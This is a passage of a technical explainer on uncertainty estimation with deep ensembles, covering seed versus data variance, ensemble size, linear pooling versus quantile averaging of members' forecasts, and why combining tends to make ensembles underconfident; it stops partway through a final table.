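Suppose each member of an ensemble has a single adjustable number, trained with squared error to predict the average wind speed on calm afternoons from nine readings with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres per second. Every member ends at the average of the nine readings, whatever its starting value, so the disagreement is zero. But nine other afternoons would have given a different average, and such averages typically differ from the true one by about 1.5/√9 = 0.5 metres per second. The members' disagreement doesn't reflect this uncertainty because they were all trained on the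 same nine readings.

For a network, the variance of the predicted mean over new data sets and new random seeds splits into two terms:

Var(μ(x)) = E_data[Var_seed(μ(x))] + Var_data(E_seed[μ(x)])

The variance of a network's predicted mean has two parts, V_seed and V_data. V_seed is the variance across seeds (random starts and example orders) with the data fixed, averaged over data sets. V_data is the variance across data sets after averaging over seeds. Disagreement among members trained on the same data set estimates only V_seed.

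Averaging the members reduces seed variation but not data variation, so the variance of the ensemble's mean is

V_data + V_seed/M

Huang and colleagues proved this for the wide networks described above. The disagreement thus leaves out V_data and includes almost all of V_seed, whereas the variance of the ensemble's mean includes V_data and only V_seed/M.

Sluijterman and colleagues measured both terms on simulated regression data. They fitted random forests, which average many decision trees, to real data sets and treated the fitted functions as the true mean and noise variance. This allowed them to draw new targets as often as they liked while the inputs stayed the same. The left half of this table gives their estimates of the two variances from 50 networks; the last two columns follow from them for five members:

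| Simulated data set | V_seed | V_data | Variance of the mean of five | Expected disagreement of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 1.52 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Concrete | 6.45 | 6.02 | 7.31 | 5.16 |
| Energy | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.0017 | 0.0016 | 0.0019 | 0.0014 |

On the Boston data, the two errors cancel almost exactly. With five members, they cancel when V_data is about 60% of V_seed. On the other three data sets, V_data is larger than that, and the disagreement is 27–30% too small.

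Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, ran a similar experiment on the durations of New York taxi trips. They divided 1.2 million trips into 100 subsets and trained five networks on each. The total variance of the predicted means was 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. A deep ensemble trained on one subset had a disagreement of 0.0083, close to the variance from the seed. Bagging gave 0.0082, so in this case bootstrap samples didn't recover the missing variance from the data.

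The omission made little difference here. The ensemble's average predicted variance was 0.122, so the missing 0.0046 would have added only about 4% to its total variance. The omission matters more to someone who needs the epistemic part alone, for instance to decide where to collect more data.

V_data depends on the amount of data and noise. On simulated protein data, Sluijterman and colleagues found that it was the larger term below about 5,000 training points, and that it then shrank more slowly than the classical 1/N, at a rate closer to 1/√N. Seeds are the main source of variance when a network has more weights than data points and the targets have little noise, according to earlier work cited in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). In regression, disagreement between networks trained on the same data set therefore misses the most variance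 when that data set is small and noisy.

Sluijterman and colleagues' remedy is to estimate V_data separately. They save a copy of each member after 70% of its training, finish training it, and simulate new targets from the Gaussians it predicts. They then train the saved copy on those targets for the remaining 30%. Starting from the saved copy keeps the retrained network near the same solution, so the change in its prediction mostly reflects the new targets. To test the method, they built 80% confidence intervals for the true mean and checked their coverage at each input over 100 simulated data sets. Coverage was closer to 80% than a standard deep ensemble's on seven of eight data sets. For prediction intervals, which also include noise, it was closer on six of eight, usually by a smaller margin. At inputs where all members shared a large error, some confidence intervals from both methods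 still had low coverage, but the remedy's coverage was better.

### Bayesian and frequentist readings

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a probability distribution over the network's weights and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The prediction is an average over all possible weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. If the members of an ensemble were random draws from the posterior, D would estimate the posterior variance of the mean, which includes the uncertainty due to limited data. Gillis and Trappenberg describe how separately trained networks reach different solutions, whereas many approximate Bayesian methods explore only the region around one solution. This is the best argument for treating members as rough posterior samples.

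However, ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network reaches each solution with the right probability. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) shows that in linear regression, members can match the exact posterior if each has its own bootstrapped data and its own random prior function, which represents beliefs before seeing data. Without the bootstrapping, the error has a lower bound that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. Standard deep ensembles use neither bootstrapping nor random prior functions, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented their method as non-Bayesian.

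In the frequentist reading, epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with new data and new seeds. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to connect this to the Bayesian reading. They measured epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the expected reduction in uncertainty about an outcome from learning the true weights, and proved that a bootstrap estimate of it becomes correct as the data set grows. They then split that estimate into a part due to the seeds and a part due to the data.

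Jain and Bates ran experiments on four classification tasks. For three of them, they trained an ensemble of 25 networks on the full data and 25 more networks on each of 25 reweighted versions of it. For the fourth, they used 10 in place of 25. The data part was 11% of the seed part for CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and 66% for a set of 900 skin images. The ensemble's disagreement was 84–98% of the seed part and ranked the test cases in almost the same order. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty.

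That conclusion goes further than the proof. The theorem assumes that the data determine a single best set of weights and that training finds it. There is then no seed variation, and all the epistemic uncertainty lies in the data part, which an ensemble can't measure. The experiments show that seed variation is often the larger term in practice, but not that it can substitute for posterior uncertainty. The data part was also larger in the regression results above, at 60–94% of the seed part in Sluijterman and colleagues' simulations and 34% on the taxi data.

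For regression, the frequentist reading is safer, in which D estimates how much one member's mean depends on the seed. D is useful because seed variation and data variation both tend to be large where data are scarce, though this does not always hold.

### How many members

A small ensemble underestimates even the seed variation. The members' distances from their own average are smaller on average than their distances from the true centre, because the average moves towards the members. With divisor M, the shortfall is exactly the variance of that average, V_seed/M:

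E[D] = V_seed − V_seed/M = (1 − 1/M) V_seed

Multiplying D by M/(M − 1), which is 1.25 for five members, removes the bias. It doesn't remove the noise in D, which is larger. If the members' means follow a Gaussian, the standard deviation of D is √(2/(M − 1)) times its expected value:

| Members | Expected D, as a share of V_seed | Standard deviation of D, relative to its expected value |
|---|---|---|
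| 2 | 50% | 141% |
| 3 | 67% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | 47% |
| 20 | 95% | 32% |

With five members, the disagreement at a single input is a very rough estimate, so using it to rank two inputs can easily put them in the wrong order. Averages over many inputs are much more reliable.

The effect on the total variance depends on how much of it comes from disagreement. On the taxi data, D was about 7% of the average predicted variance, so a 20% error in D changes the total by about 1%. Correcting the bias doesn't always help, because the corrected value estimates the seed variance of one member, while the seed variance of the ensemble's mean is only V_seed/M. On the Boston data above, the correction would turn a nearly exact match into an overestimate of 25%.

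Gains in predictive quality also shrink quickly as networks are added. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet, a large image classification task, NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten.

### Cost, and what cheaper variants give up

An ensemble of M members needs M times the training computation, M stored sets of weights and M evaluations for every prediction. Training the members in parallel can keep the waiting time about the same, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. Sluijterman and colleagues' extra retraining adds 30% to the training computation and doubles the number of evaluations. Bootstrapping whole ensembles takes far more computation, because 25 bootstrap samples with five members each require training 125 networks.

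Cheaper variants save computation by sharing something between the members, which usually makes them more alike:

| Variant | How it produces several predictions | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | Saves copies of one network at several points in a single training run | Independent starting points |
| BatchEnsemble | Uses one main set of weights with small adjustments for each member | Most of the freedom to differ |
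| Last-layer ensemble | Gives one shared network several output layers | Differences in the learned features, so members share their errors |
| SWAG | Fits a Gaussian to the weights visited in one training run and samples from it | Solutions far from the one that run found |

In Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, the strongest uncertainty estimates come only from methods with explicit members that differ throughout the network, which excludes the last-layer ensemble and SWAG.

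Huang and colleagues remove the seed variation instead of measuring it. They train one extra network from the same starting weights, with every target set to the average output of untrained networks, which is zero in the simplest case. The extra network's output contains only the contribution of the random start, so subtracting it removes that contribution. At the distant input in the earlier example, the extra networks would output 0.30 and −0.54. Subtracting these from 0.70 and −0.14 gives 0.40 both times, the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. Two trained networks thus replace many, and a few more allow a confidence interval that covers data variation. The guarantee holds only for very wide networks trained on squared error, so it does not cover probabilistic networks trained on the NLL.

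## Combining the members into one prediction

Five members give five Gaussians for each input, but a user usually wants one distribution that gives a prediction and an interval. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues average the members' probability densities with equal weights. Statisticians call this the linear pool and used it to combine expert judgements long before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, traces it at least to a 1961 paper by Stone.

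### The mean and variance of the mixture

The average of the members' densities is

p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ N(y; μₘ, σₘ²)

where μₘ and σₘ² are the mean and variance that member m predicts at x. This is a mixture distribution. To draw an outcome from it, one picks a member at random and then draws from that member's Gaussian.

The mixture's mean is the average of the members' means, μ̄. Its variance follows from the rule that a variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. A Gaussian with mean μₘ and variance σₘ² has an average square of σₘ² + μₘ², so

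Var(y | x) = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + [(1/M) Σ μₘ² − μ̄²]

The term in square brackets is the disagreement D, so the total variance is the average predicted variance plus D. The formula is exact only when D is computed with divisor M. If D is multiplied by M/(M − 1) to correct its bias, the total is no longer the variance of the mixture.

Suppose five members predict mean wind speeds of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 metres per second, with variances of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. The average mean is 10 and the average variance is 1.0. The members' means differ from 10 by 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0, so the average squared difference is D = 2/5 = 0.4. The total variance is 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the standard deviation is 1.18. A Gaussian with this mean and variance has a 90% interval of 10 ± 1.95.

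D also measures how much averaging improves the prediction. For any outcome y,

(y − μ̄)² = (1/M) Σ (y − μₘ)² − D

If the wind blows at 12, the members' squared errors are 4, 1, 9, 4 and 4, which average 4.4, and the squared error of the ensemble's mean is 4.0. The difference is 0.4 for any outcome. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) proves the same kind of identity for a family of scores that includes the CRPS. The linear pool's CRPS equals the members' average CRPS minus a measure of disagreement that doesn't depend on the outcome. This measure compares whole distributions, so it is positive even when two members predict the same mean but different variances.

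The NLL is not in this family. The mixture's NLL is still never higher than the members' average NLL, because the negative logarithm is convex, but the size of the improvement depends on the outcome.

Disagreement among the members makes the ensemble's mean more accurate and its predicted distribution wider, so an ensemble of well-calibrated members can be underconfident.

### Replacing the mixture with one Gaussian

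The quantiles of a mixture have no simple formula, so finding a prediction interval takes a numerical search or a large sample. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues avoid this by replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

In the wind example, the Gaussian approximates the mixture closely. The exact 90% interval of the mixture runs from 8.11 to 12.00, and the Gaussian's runs from 8.05 to 11.95. The mixture's interval is higher because the member with the highest mean also has the largest variance, which skews the mixture slightly upwards.

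Replacing the mixture with a single Gaussian misleads when the members fall into two clusters. Suppose three members predict a mean of 6 and two predict 12, all with a variance of 1. The average mean is 8.4, the variance of the means, D, is 8.64, and the total variance is 9.64. The Gaussian peaks at 8.4, where every member gives the wind little probability of being. It puts 25% of its probability between 8 and 10, compared with 2% for the mixture. Its 90% interval runs from 3.3 to 13.5, a width of 10.2. The ranges from 4.2 to 7.8 and from 10.5 to 13.5 together hold 90% of the mixture's probability, and their combined width is 6.6.

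Members can form clusters like these when they settle in different minima of the loss, as in the earlier example of outcomes concentrated near 2 and near 5. Comparing the gap between the clusters with the predicted standard deviations is a quick way to check whether the mixture has two peaks. An equally weighted mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

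The Gaussian can also be wrong when all the means agree. If two members both predict a mean of 10, with variances of 0.1 and 1.9, then D is zero and the total variance is 1. The mixture puts 1.5% of its probability more than 3 units from the mean, and the Gaussian puts 0.27% there. To estimate the probability of a rare large deviation, it is therefore better to use the mixture, which only requires averaging the members' probabilities for that event.

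### How far the two terms separate noise from ignorance

Researchers usually treat the average predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and D as epistemic uncertainty. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, apply this interpretation to properties of airborne particles that are expensive to measure. They want to spend a limited budget on samples where the model lacks knowledge rather than on those where the outcomes are noisy.

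If every member's predicted variance has settled at the noise variance τ² plus the squared error of its own mean, and m is the true mean at x, the average variance is

(1/M) Σ σₘ² = τ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − m)² = τ² + (μ̄ − m)² + D

The last step uses the squared-error identity from above, with m in place of y. The supposedly aleatoric term then contains the noise, the squared error that remains after averaging the members, and the disagreement D. The total variance therefore includes D twice.

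The sine wave from the section on training one network shows that the labels can be misleading. Suppose all five members fit the same flat line through the wave. Each predicts a variance of about 0.08 and D is close to zero, so nearly all the uncertainty would usually be interpreted as noise. But the true noise variance is 0.0001, so a better fit would remove more than 99% of the predicted variance. The total variance matches the errors that occur, but someone using D to decide where to collect data or improve the model would see no reason to do either.

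If the members have overfitted, even the total variance is wrong, because their predicted variances are too small. D can't make up for an error that the members share. It depends only on the differences between their means, so adding 3 to every mean leaves it unchanged. In the wind example, suppose the true mean is 13 instead of 10 and the noise variance is 1. The expected squared error of the ensemble's prediction is then 1 + 9 = 10, but its total variance is still 1.4. Shared errors are likely when the members have the same architecture, lack the same input or learn from the same unrepresentative data.

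The two terms also omit uncertainty about the noise itself. If two members predict the same mean but variances of 0.1 and 1.9, D is zero and the average variance is 1, just as if both had predicted a variance of 1.

The split can still help rank inputs. Jiang and colleagues train the mean on squared error, fit the variance separately, and choose samples by the members' disagreement, giving it less weight where the predicted noise is high. On their main data set of particle simulations, this improved R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains, by 9.6% with 45.6% fewer labels. However, the weighting could also steer measurements away from a region that every member fits badly, since the predicted noise is high there too.

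The two terms can also be on different scales. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, object that deep ensembles fix their relative weight at one. They build the interval from two separate widths,

prediction ± (γ₁ × aleatoric width + γ₂ × epistemic width)

and choose γ₁ and γ₂ with held-out data. Across 17 data sets, their intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two calibrated baselines that each used one component, with the intended coverage. Their main tests used ensembles of other models, but they report similar gains when deep ensembles supplied the epistemic part. Such weights can correct a D that is too small by a constant factor everywhere. They can't help at an input where D is near zero and the shared error is large.

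### Averaging quantiles instead of densities

Quantile averaging combines the members in another way. The p-quantile of a distribution is the value that the outcome stays at or below with probability p. At each level p, quantile averaging takes the mean of the members' p-quantiles:

Q(p) = (1/M) Σ Qₘ(p)

The p-quantile of member m's Gaussian is μₘ + σₘzₚ, where zₚ is the p-quantile of N(0, 1). Averaging these quantiles over the members gives μ̄ + σ̄zₚ, where μ̄ and σ̄ are the averages of the members' means and standard deviations, so the result is again a Gaussian. In the wind example, the standard deviations average 0.997 and the 90% interval is 10 ± 1.64.

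The width of the quantile-averaged prediction does not depend on D, the variance of the members' means. The linear pool's variance is larger by D plus the variance of the members' standard deviations, which in the example is 0.4 + 0.005. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows more generally that the two rules have the same mean and that quantile averaging has the lower variance.

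The Gaussian that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use has the same variance as the linear pool, 1.4 in the example, so findings about the width of the linear pool apply to it. People sometimes mistake it for quantile averaging, which also produces a single Gaussian.

Quantile averaging also never has a worse CRPS than its members do on average, but its gain depends on the outcome. The CRPS adds up, over all levels p, a loss proportional to the distance between the outcome and the predicted p-quantile. Averaging reduces this loss only when the outcome falls between the members' quantiles. In the example, the members' medians are 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10. If the outcome is 10.5, their distances from it average 0.7, while the averaged median is 0.5 away. If the outcome is 14, both distances are 4, so averaging doesn't reduce the loss at the median.

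This rule also does poorly when the members form two clusters. With three means at 6 and two at 12, it predicts N(8.4, 1), whose 90% interval runs from 6.8 to 10.0. If the mixture is correct, only about 15% of outcomes fall in that interval.

Quantile averaging goes back to the biologist Vincent in 1912 and is sometimes called Vincentization. According to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021), simple methods of this type have won several forecasting competitions. The evidence from human experts is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that quantile averaging did better on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* reanalysed 49 studies of expert judgement and found that forecasts from quantile averaging were the most informative but less statistically accurate. In 28 of the studies, a test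 at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that they were accurate. Experts often have different information, so differences between their forecasts may be a good indication of how uncertain the outcome is. The members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data and differ only by chance, so averaging out their differences is more reasonable.

### Schulz and Lerch's experiments

Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, compared the two rules on three types of network. The first outputs the parameters of a fixed distribution, as the networks in a deep ensemble do, the second a flexible quantile curve, and the third a histogram. Besides plain quantile averaging, they tested versions that add a constant to the combined quantiles, multiply them by a weight, or do both. They estimated the constant and the weight by minimizing the CRPS on validation data.

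In their simulations, Schulz and Lerch trained 40 members of each type, each on 6,000 cases, and tested them on 10,000 others. They combined the first 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40 members, and repeated everything 50 times. They measured the gain from combining as a share of the gap in CRPS between the average single network and an ideal forecast that uses the true distribution. A gain of 10% therefore means combining closed a tenth of this gap, and the CRPS itself fell by less than 10%.

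The target in the first scenario was a linear function of five inputs plus Gaussian noise, whose size also varied with the inputs. For the Gaussian networks, quantile averaging improved the forecasts by up to 12.5% and the linear pool by at most 2.5%. The individual networks were already close to calibrated, with intervals slightly too short. Quantile averaging raised the coverage without changing the average interval length, presumably because the averaged means were closer to the outcomes. The linear pool lengthened the intervals. Estimating the constant and the weight didn't help, and in a few runs it made the forecasts worse than those of the average single network.

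The results for the histogram networks were different. These networks' intervals were more than twice as long as the ideal ones, and neither the linear pool nor plain quantile averaging could correct this. The versions with a fitted weight corrected it by using a smaller weight, which narrows the distribution, and they performed much better. Even so, the histogram networks' combined forecasts remained worse than those of the other two types.

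The second scenario had a strongly nonlinear mean and skewed noise, so a Gaussian was the wrong shape. Here the order reversed for the Gaussian networks. The linear pool had the better CRPS, possibly because a mixture of Gaussians can be skewed, whereas averaging the quantiles of Gaussians always gives another Gaussian. However, the linear pool's intervals were the longest, and their coverage was further from the intended level. The reversal didn't extend to the other network types. For the quantile-curve networks, every rule gained up to 16%, and for the histogram networks, quantile averaging did better.

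The case study used forecasts of wind gusts at 175 German weather stations between 2010 and 2016, with data from Schulz and Lerch (2021), *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*. The networks corrected errors in the output of the German weather service's forecasting model. Schulz and Lerch trained 100 networks for each type of network and each of four lead times between 0 and 18 hours. From these they drew 20 random groups of each size, with sizes ranging from 2 to 40.

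The ideal forecast is unknown for real data, so gains here are measured as a percentage of the CRPS itself. The linear pool improved the parametric and quantile-curve networks by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging improved them more. The versions with a fitted constant performed best, but they also had the largest average errors because winds were weaker in the test data than in the validation data used for fitting.

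Most of the gain came from the first ten members, and adding members beyond 20 changed little. This pattern was clearer in the wind gust data than in the simulations. Schulz and Lerch recommend at least ten members, twice the default of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

### Later comparisons

The 2022 paper concluded that quantile averaging is often better for deep ensembles. The much larger published version, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), gives advice that depends on the members. It covers seven ways of producing members and 12 data sets, which comprise wind forecasts, two simulations and nine common benchmarks with 308 to 45,730 cases. One way of producing members is to train each network separately from a different random start. Others obtain several predictions from a single trained network, for example by switching off random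 units at each prediction (dropout).

For the Gaussian networks, the linear pool and plain quantile averaging each had the lower CRPS in about half of the cases. For the histogram networks, quantile averaging had the lower CRPS in about three quarters of the cases. It was also better more often on larger data sets and when all the members came from one trained network. However, the linear pool was clearly better on the protein data, the largest of the nine benchmarks. When Schulz and colleagues ranked all five rules, the linear pool was usually either the best or the worst. It tended to do well when the members' own intervals covered too few outcomes, and quantile averaging did well otherwise.

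The first few members again gave most of the improvement. Two gave nearly half of what the largest ensembles gained, and eight gave about 90%. The separately trained members seemed to have the lowest CRPS overall, though the study wasn't designed to rank ways of producing members.

Near-equal results under the CRPS don't mean that the two rules give similar intervals. In the wind example, the linear pool's interval is 19% wider. The table gives the expected scores if the outcomes are Gaussian around the predicted mean of 10, for two possible values of their true variance:

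| True variance | Combined forecast | Expected CRPS | Expected NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Quantile averaging | 0.564 | 1.419 |
| 1.0 | Linear pool, as one Gaussian | 0.569 | 1.444 |
| 1.4 | Quantile averaging | 0.672 | 1.620 |
| 1.4 | Linear pool, as one Gaussian | 0.668 | 1.587 |

Choosing the wrong rule worsens CRPS by less than 1%, whichever rule that is, so a CRPS comparison on a small test set can easily favour the wrong one. Both rules use the same trained members, so a user can also compare their coverage and NLL on held-out data without further training.

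## When combining improves calibration and when it harms it

Disagreement between members widens an ensemble's prediction and makes its mean more accurate. Both effects move the ensemble towards underconfidence, and they are exactly the same size in terms of variance. Whether this improves calibration depends on how overconfident the members were.

### Why the difference grows by 2D

Take one input with outcome y, and split each member's error in two:

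y − μₘ = (y − μ̄) + (μ̄ − μₘ)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives (y − μ̄)², plus the average of (μ̄ − μₘ)², which is D, plus a cross term. The cross term is 2(y − μ̄) times the average of (μ̄ − μₘ), and that average is zero because μ̄ is the mean of the μₘ. This proves the identity from the previous section:

(y − μ̄)² = (1/M) Σ (y − μₘ)² − D

The ensemble's variance is the members' average variance plus D. Call the predicted variance minus the squared error the gap. Subtracting the squared error from the variance gives

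ensemble's gap = members' average gap + 2D

This holds for every input and outcome, so it also holds on average over any test set. An average gap above zero means underconfidence, and one below zero means overconfidence. The proof doesn't assume Gaussian errors or successful training.

In the wind example with an outcome of 12, the ensemble's gap is −2.6, which is 0.8 higher than the members' average gap of −3.4. This difference is twice D, which is 0.4.

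Knüppel and Krüger derived the 2D result for combined economic forecasts in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, and they trace its squared-error half back at least to a 1983 paper by Engle. Yang and Yee (2023) proved the result for deep ensembles in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) had already proved the counterpart for two-class classification in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*.

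Rahaman and Thiery also averaged 30 image classifiers on each of three data sets, and the averages were always less confident than the individual networks. Networks trained on blends of pairs of images already tend to be underconfident, and averaging made their calibration worse. With SWAG on the CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, the calibration error rose from 3.3% for single models to 5.5% for the ensemble. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) reached the same conclusion for members that were each calibrated beforehand. In El Niño forecasts, *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that ensembles had a larger calibration error than almost all of their members, although the ensembles were still well calibrated.

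### How much overconfidence an ensemble can absorb

Suppose the members' squared error averages 1.00 and D averages 0.10. The ensemble's squared error is then 0.90, whatever variances the members predict. The table shows three possible values of the members' variance. The coverage figures assume Gaussian errors with the same variance at every input.

| Members' variance | Members' coverage at 95% | Ensemble's variance | Ensemble's squared error | Ensemble's coverage at 95% | Ensemble |
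|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95% | Calibrated |
| 1.00 | 95% | 1.10 | 0.90 | 97% | Underconfident |
| 0.50 | 83% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 89% | Still overconfident |

The ensemble is calibrated when the members' variance falls short of their squared error by 2D, which is 0.20 here. It is better calibrated than its members whenever the shortfall is more than D. With a shortfall of exactly D, the members have a variance of 0.90 and a squared error of 1.00, while the ensemble has a variance of 1.00 and a squared error of 0.90, so the members are overconfident and the ensemble is underconfident by the same amount. If the shortfall is smaller than D, or the members are underconfident, combining makes calibration worse.

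The comparison is with the average member, so a user whose single network is unusually good or bad may see a different result.

The size of the effect depends on how large D is compared with the noise. It was small on the New York taxi data. If the members had been perfectly calibrated, the ensemble's standard deviation would have been about 7% too large, and its 95% intervals would have covered 96.4% of outcomes. When the targets have almost no noise, D can make up most of the variance, and the excess can be large.

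### Noise, shared error and seed variance

The members' shortfall is easier to predict if one knows what their errors consist of. At a given input, let τ² be the noise variance and V the variance of a member's mean across random seeds. Let B be the squared error that remains after averaging infinitely many members. All members share this error, which comes from the particular training set and from anything the architecture can't fit. The expected values are then:

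- a member's squared error: τ² + B + V
- the ensemble's squared error: τ² + B + V/M
- the disagreement D: V(1 − 1/M)

Suppose the members predict the noise variance correctly and nothing more. The ensemble's variance is then τ² + V(1 − 1/M), and its gap is

V(1 − 1/M) − V/M − B = V(1 − 2/M) − B

The ensemble is calibrated on average when

B = V(1 − 2/M)

D adds nearly all of the seed variance to the predicted variance, although averaging has already removed most of it from the error. This creates a surplus in the predicted variance. The predicted variance also leaves out the shared error, because that error is the same in every member. The ensemble is calibrated only if the surplus happens to equal the missing shared error.

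The first row of the table above is an example of this with five members. If the noise variance is 0.80 and V is 0.125, then D is 0.10. Subtracting the noise variance and V from a member's squared error of 1.00 gives a B of 0.075, which is 60% of V, as the condition requires.

A two-member ensemble has no surplus, so it is calibrated only if there is no shared error. With ten members, B must be 80% of V for calibration, and with very many members it must equal V. A single network that predicts only the noise is overconfident unless both B and V are zero.

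Adding members therefore moves an ensemble towards underconfidence, even though its mean becomes more accurate. With the same noise, B and V as in the example, an ensemble of two predicts a variance of 0.86 and has a squared error of 0.94, while an ensemble of 20 predicts a variance of 0.92 and has a squared error of 0.88.

If B consists only of variation from the training data, meeting the condition on the simulated data sets of Sluijterman and colleagues takes about five members for Boston housing, 20 for energy and 30 for concrete. The taxi data need only about three. Any systematic error in the networks increases B and the number of members required, and if B is larger than V, no number is enough.

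The ensemble members probably share a substantial part of their error. *Forecast combinations* notes that averaging works best when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, which rarely happens when they come from similar methods and overlapping data, as the members' forecasts do.

Real members don't predict the noise variance τ² exactly. If their average variance is τ² + a, the ensemble's gap is a + V(1 − 2/M) − B. Members whose variance collapsed during training have a negative a. For members calibrated on held-out data, a equals B + V, so the gap is 2V(1 − 1/M), twice the expected D. How D should be used therefore depends on how the members learned their variances.

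Yang and Yee found that their ensembles became more underconfident as they added members. They trained ensembles of 2, 4, 8 and 16 networks to predict six aerodynamic coefficients of a missile, using simulated results for 9,800 flow conditions. They then searched for the scaling factor for the predicted standard deviation that minimized the NLL on held-out data. A factor below 1 means that the ensemble was underconfident. Averaged over the six coefficients, the factor was 0.771 for two members, 0.345 for four, 0.186 for eight and 0.135 for 16.

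The 2D result explains the direction of this trend but not its size. The expected D for 16 members is less than twice that for two, and accuracy hardly changed, yet the factors imply that the variance grew about thirtyfold relative to the squared errors. Chance may explain part of the difference. With two members, D is sometimes close to zero, and the NLL penalizes the resulting narrow predictions so heavily that the fitted factor is larger than most inputs require.

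### Theorems about pooled forecasts

The 2D result concerns only the variance, but Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved a similar result for the whole distribution in *Combining Predictive Distributions*. They use the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the value of the predicted cumulative distribution at the outcome. An outcome at the forecast's 90% quantile, for example, has a PIT of 0.9. A calibrated forecast has PITs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. When the forecasts are too wide, outcomes fall near the middle more often, so the PITs have a smaller variance.

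Gneiting and Ranjan call a forecast neutrally dispersed if the PIT's variance is 1/12 and overdispersed if it is less. Their theorem assumes at least two forecasts, fixed positive weights that sum to one, and that any two of the forecasts differ with positive probability. Under these conditions:

- The linear pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member.
- If all members are neutrally dispersed, and each one's PIT can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the pool is overdispersed.

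The theorem holds because the pool averages the members' cumulative distributions, so its PIT is the weighted average of theirs. The variance of an average can't exceed the largest variance among its parts, and can equal it only if the parts are perfectly correlated, which the second set of conditions rules out. The theorem applies to the mixture itself, whereas the 2D result also covers the single Gaussian that usually replaces it.

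The theorem assumes only neutral dispersion, which is weaker than full calibration. A second theorem covers ideal forecasts, each of which is the true distribution of the outcome given what its forecaster knows. If such forecasts differ, their linear pool is never the true distribution of the outcome given all the forecasts.

An overdispersed pool can still be a better forecast than its members if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of calibration. Gneiting and Ranjan simulated three forecasters who shared one input and each had one private input. Each forecaster predicted the correct distribution given its two inputs. On 500 test cases, the PIT variances were 0.081, 0.086 and 0.085 for the individual forecasts and 0.066 for the pool, but the pool had a lower average NLL, at 1.922 compared with 1.992 for the best individual forecast.

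The 2026 version of Krüger's paper extends the 2D result to the CRPS and other kernel scores, a family that includes squared error. A forecast's expected score is the average score it would get if outcomes followed the forecast distribution. For squared error this is the predicted variance, and for the CRPS of a Gaussian forecast it is σ/√π. Krüger calls a forecast realistic if its actual average score equals its expected score, and underconfident if the actual score is lower, meaning better.

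The pool's actual score is the members' average score minus a disagreement term (Krüger's Proposition 5.1), and its expected score is the members' average expected score plus the same term. If all the members are realistic and the weights are fixed, the pool is therefore underconfident by twice the average disagreement (Proposition 6.9). The disagreement term for the CRPS isn't equal to D, and Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the NLL.

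Averaging quantiles doesn't avoid the problem. Under the CRPS, the quantile average has exactly the average of the members' expected scores. For Gaussians this is easy to see, because its standard deviation is the average of theirs. But its actual score is better than the members' average, so realistic members again give an underconfident combination. Proposition 6.10 requires the following conditions:

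- The target is a single number, and the weights are fixed.
- The members' cumulative distributions increase strictly over some interval, so that the quantiles are unique.
- For some range of quantile levels, the outcome has a positive probability of falling between the members' lowest and highest quantiles.

The proposition also shows that the quantile average has an expected score no higher than the linear pool's.

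A model is auto-calibrated if, whenever it predicts a given distribution, the outcomes have that distribution. By Proposition 6.11, if all members are auto-calibrated and the last two conditions hold, their quantile average is not. Being auto-calibrated is stricter than being realistic, and neural networks rarely meet this assumption. Random seed error makes some predicted means too high and others too low, so outcomes tend to be less extreme than the most extreme predictions.

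Krüger illustrates both failures with an outcome that is the sum of three independent standard Gaussian numbers and noise. Each of three forecasters sees one of the numbers and predicts the correct distribution given that number. The noise variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the forecasters know which. These are the resulting averages, including the expected CRPS, which follows from the same set-up:

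| Forecast | Predicted variance | Squared error | Expected CRPS | Actual CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 3.50 | 3.50 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
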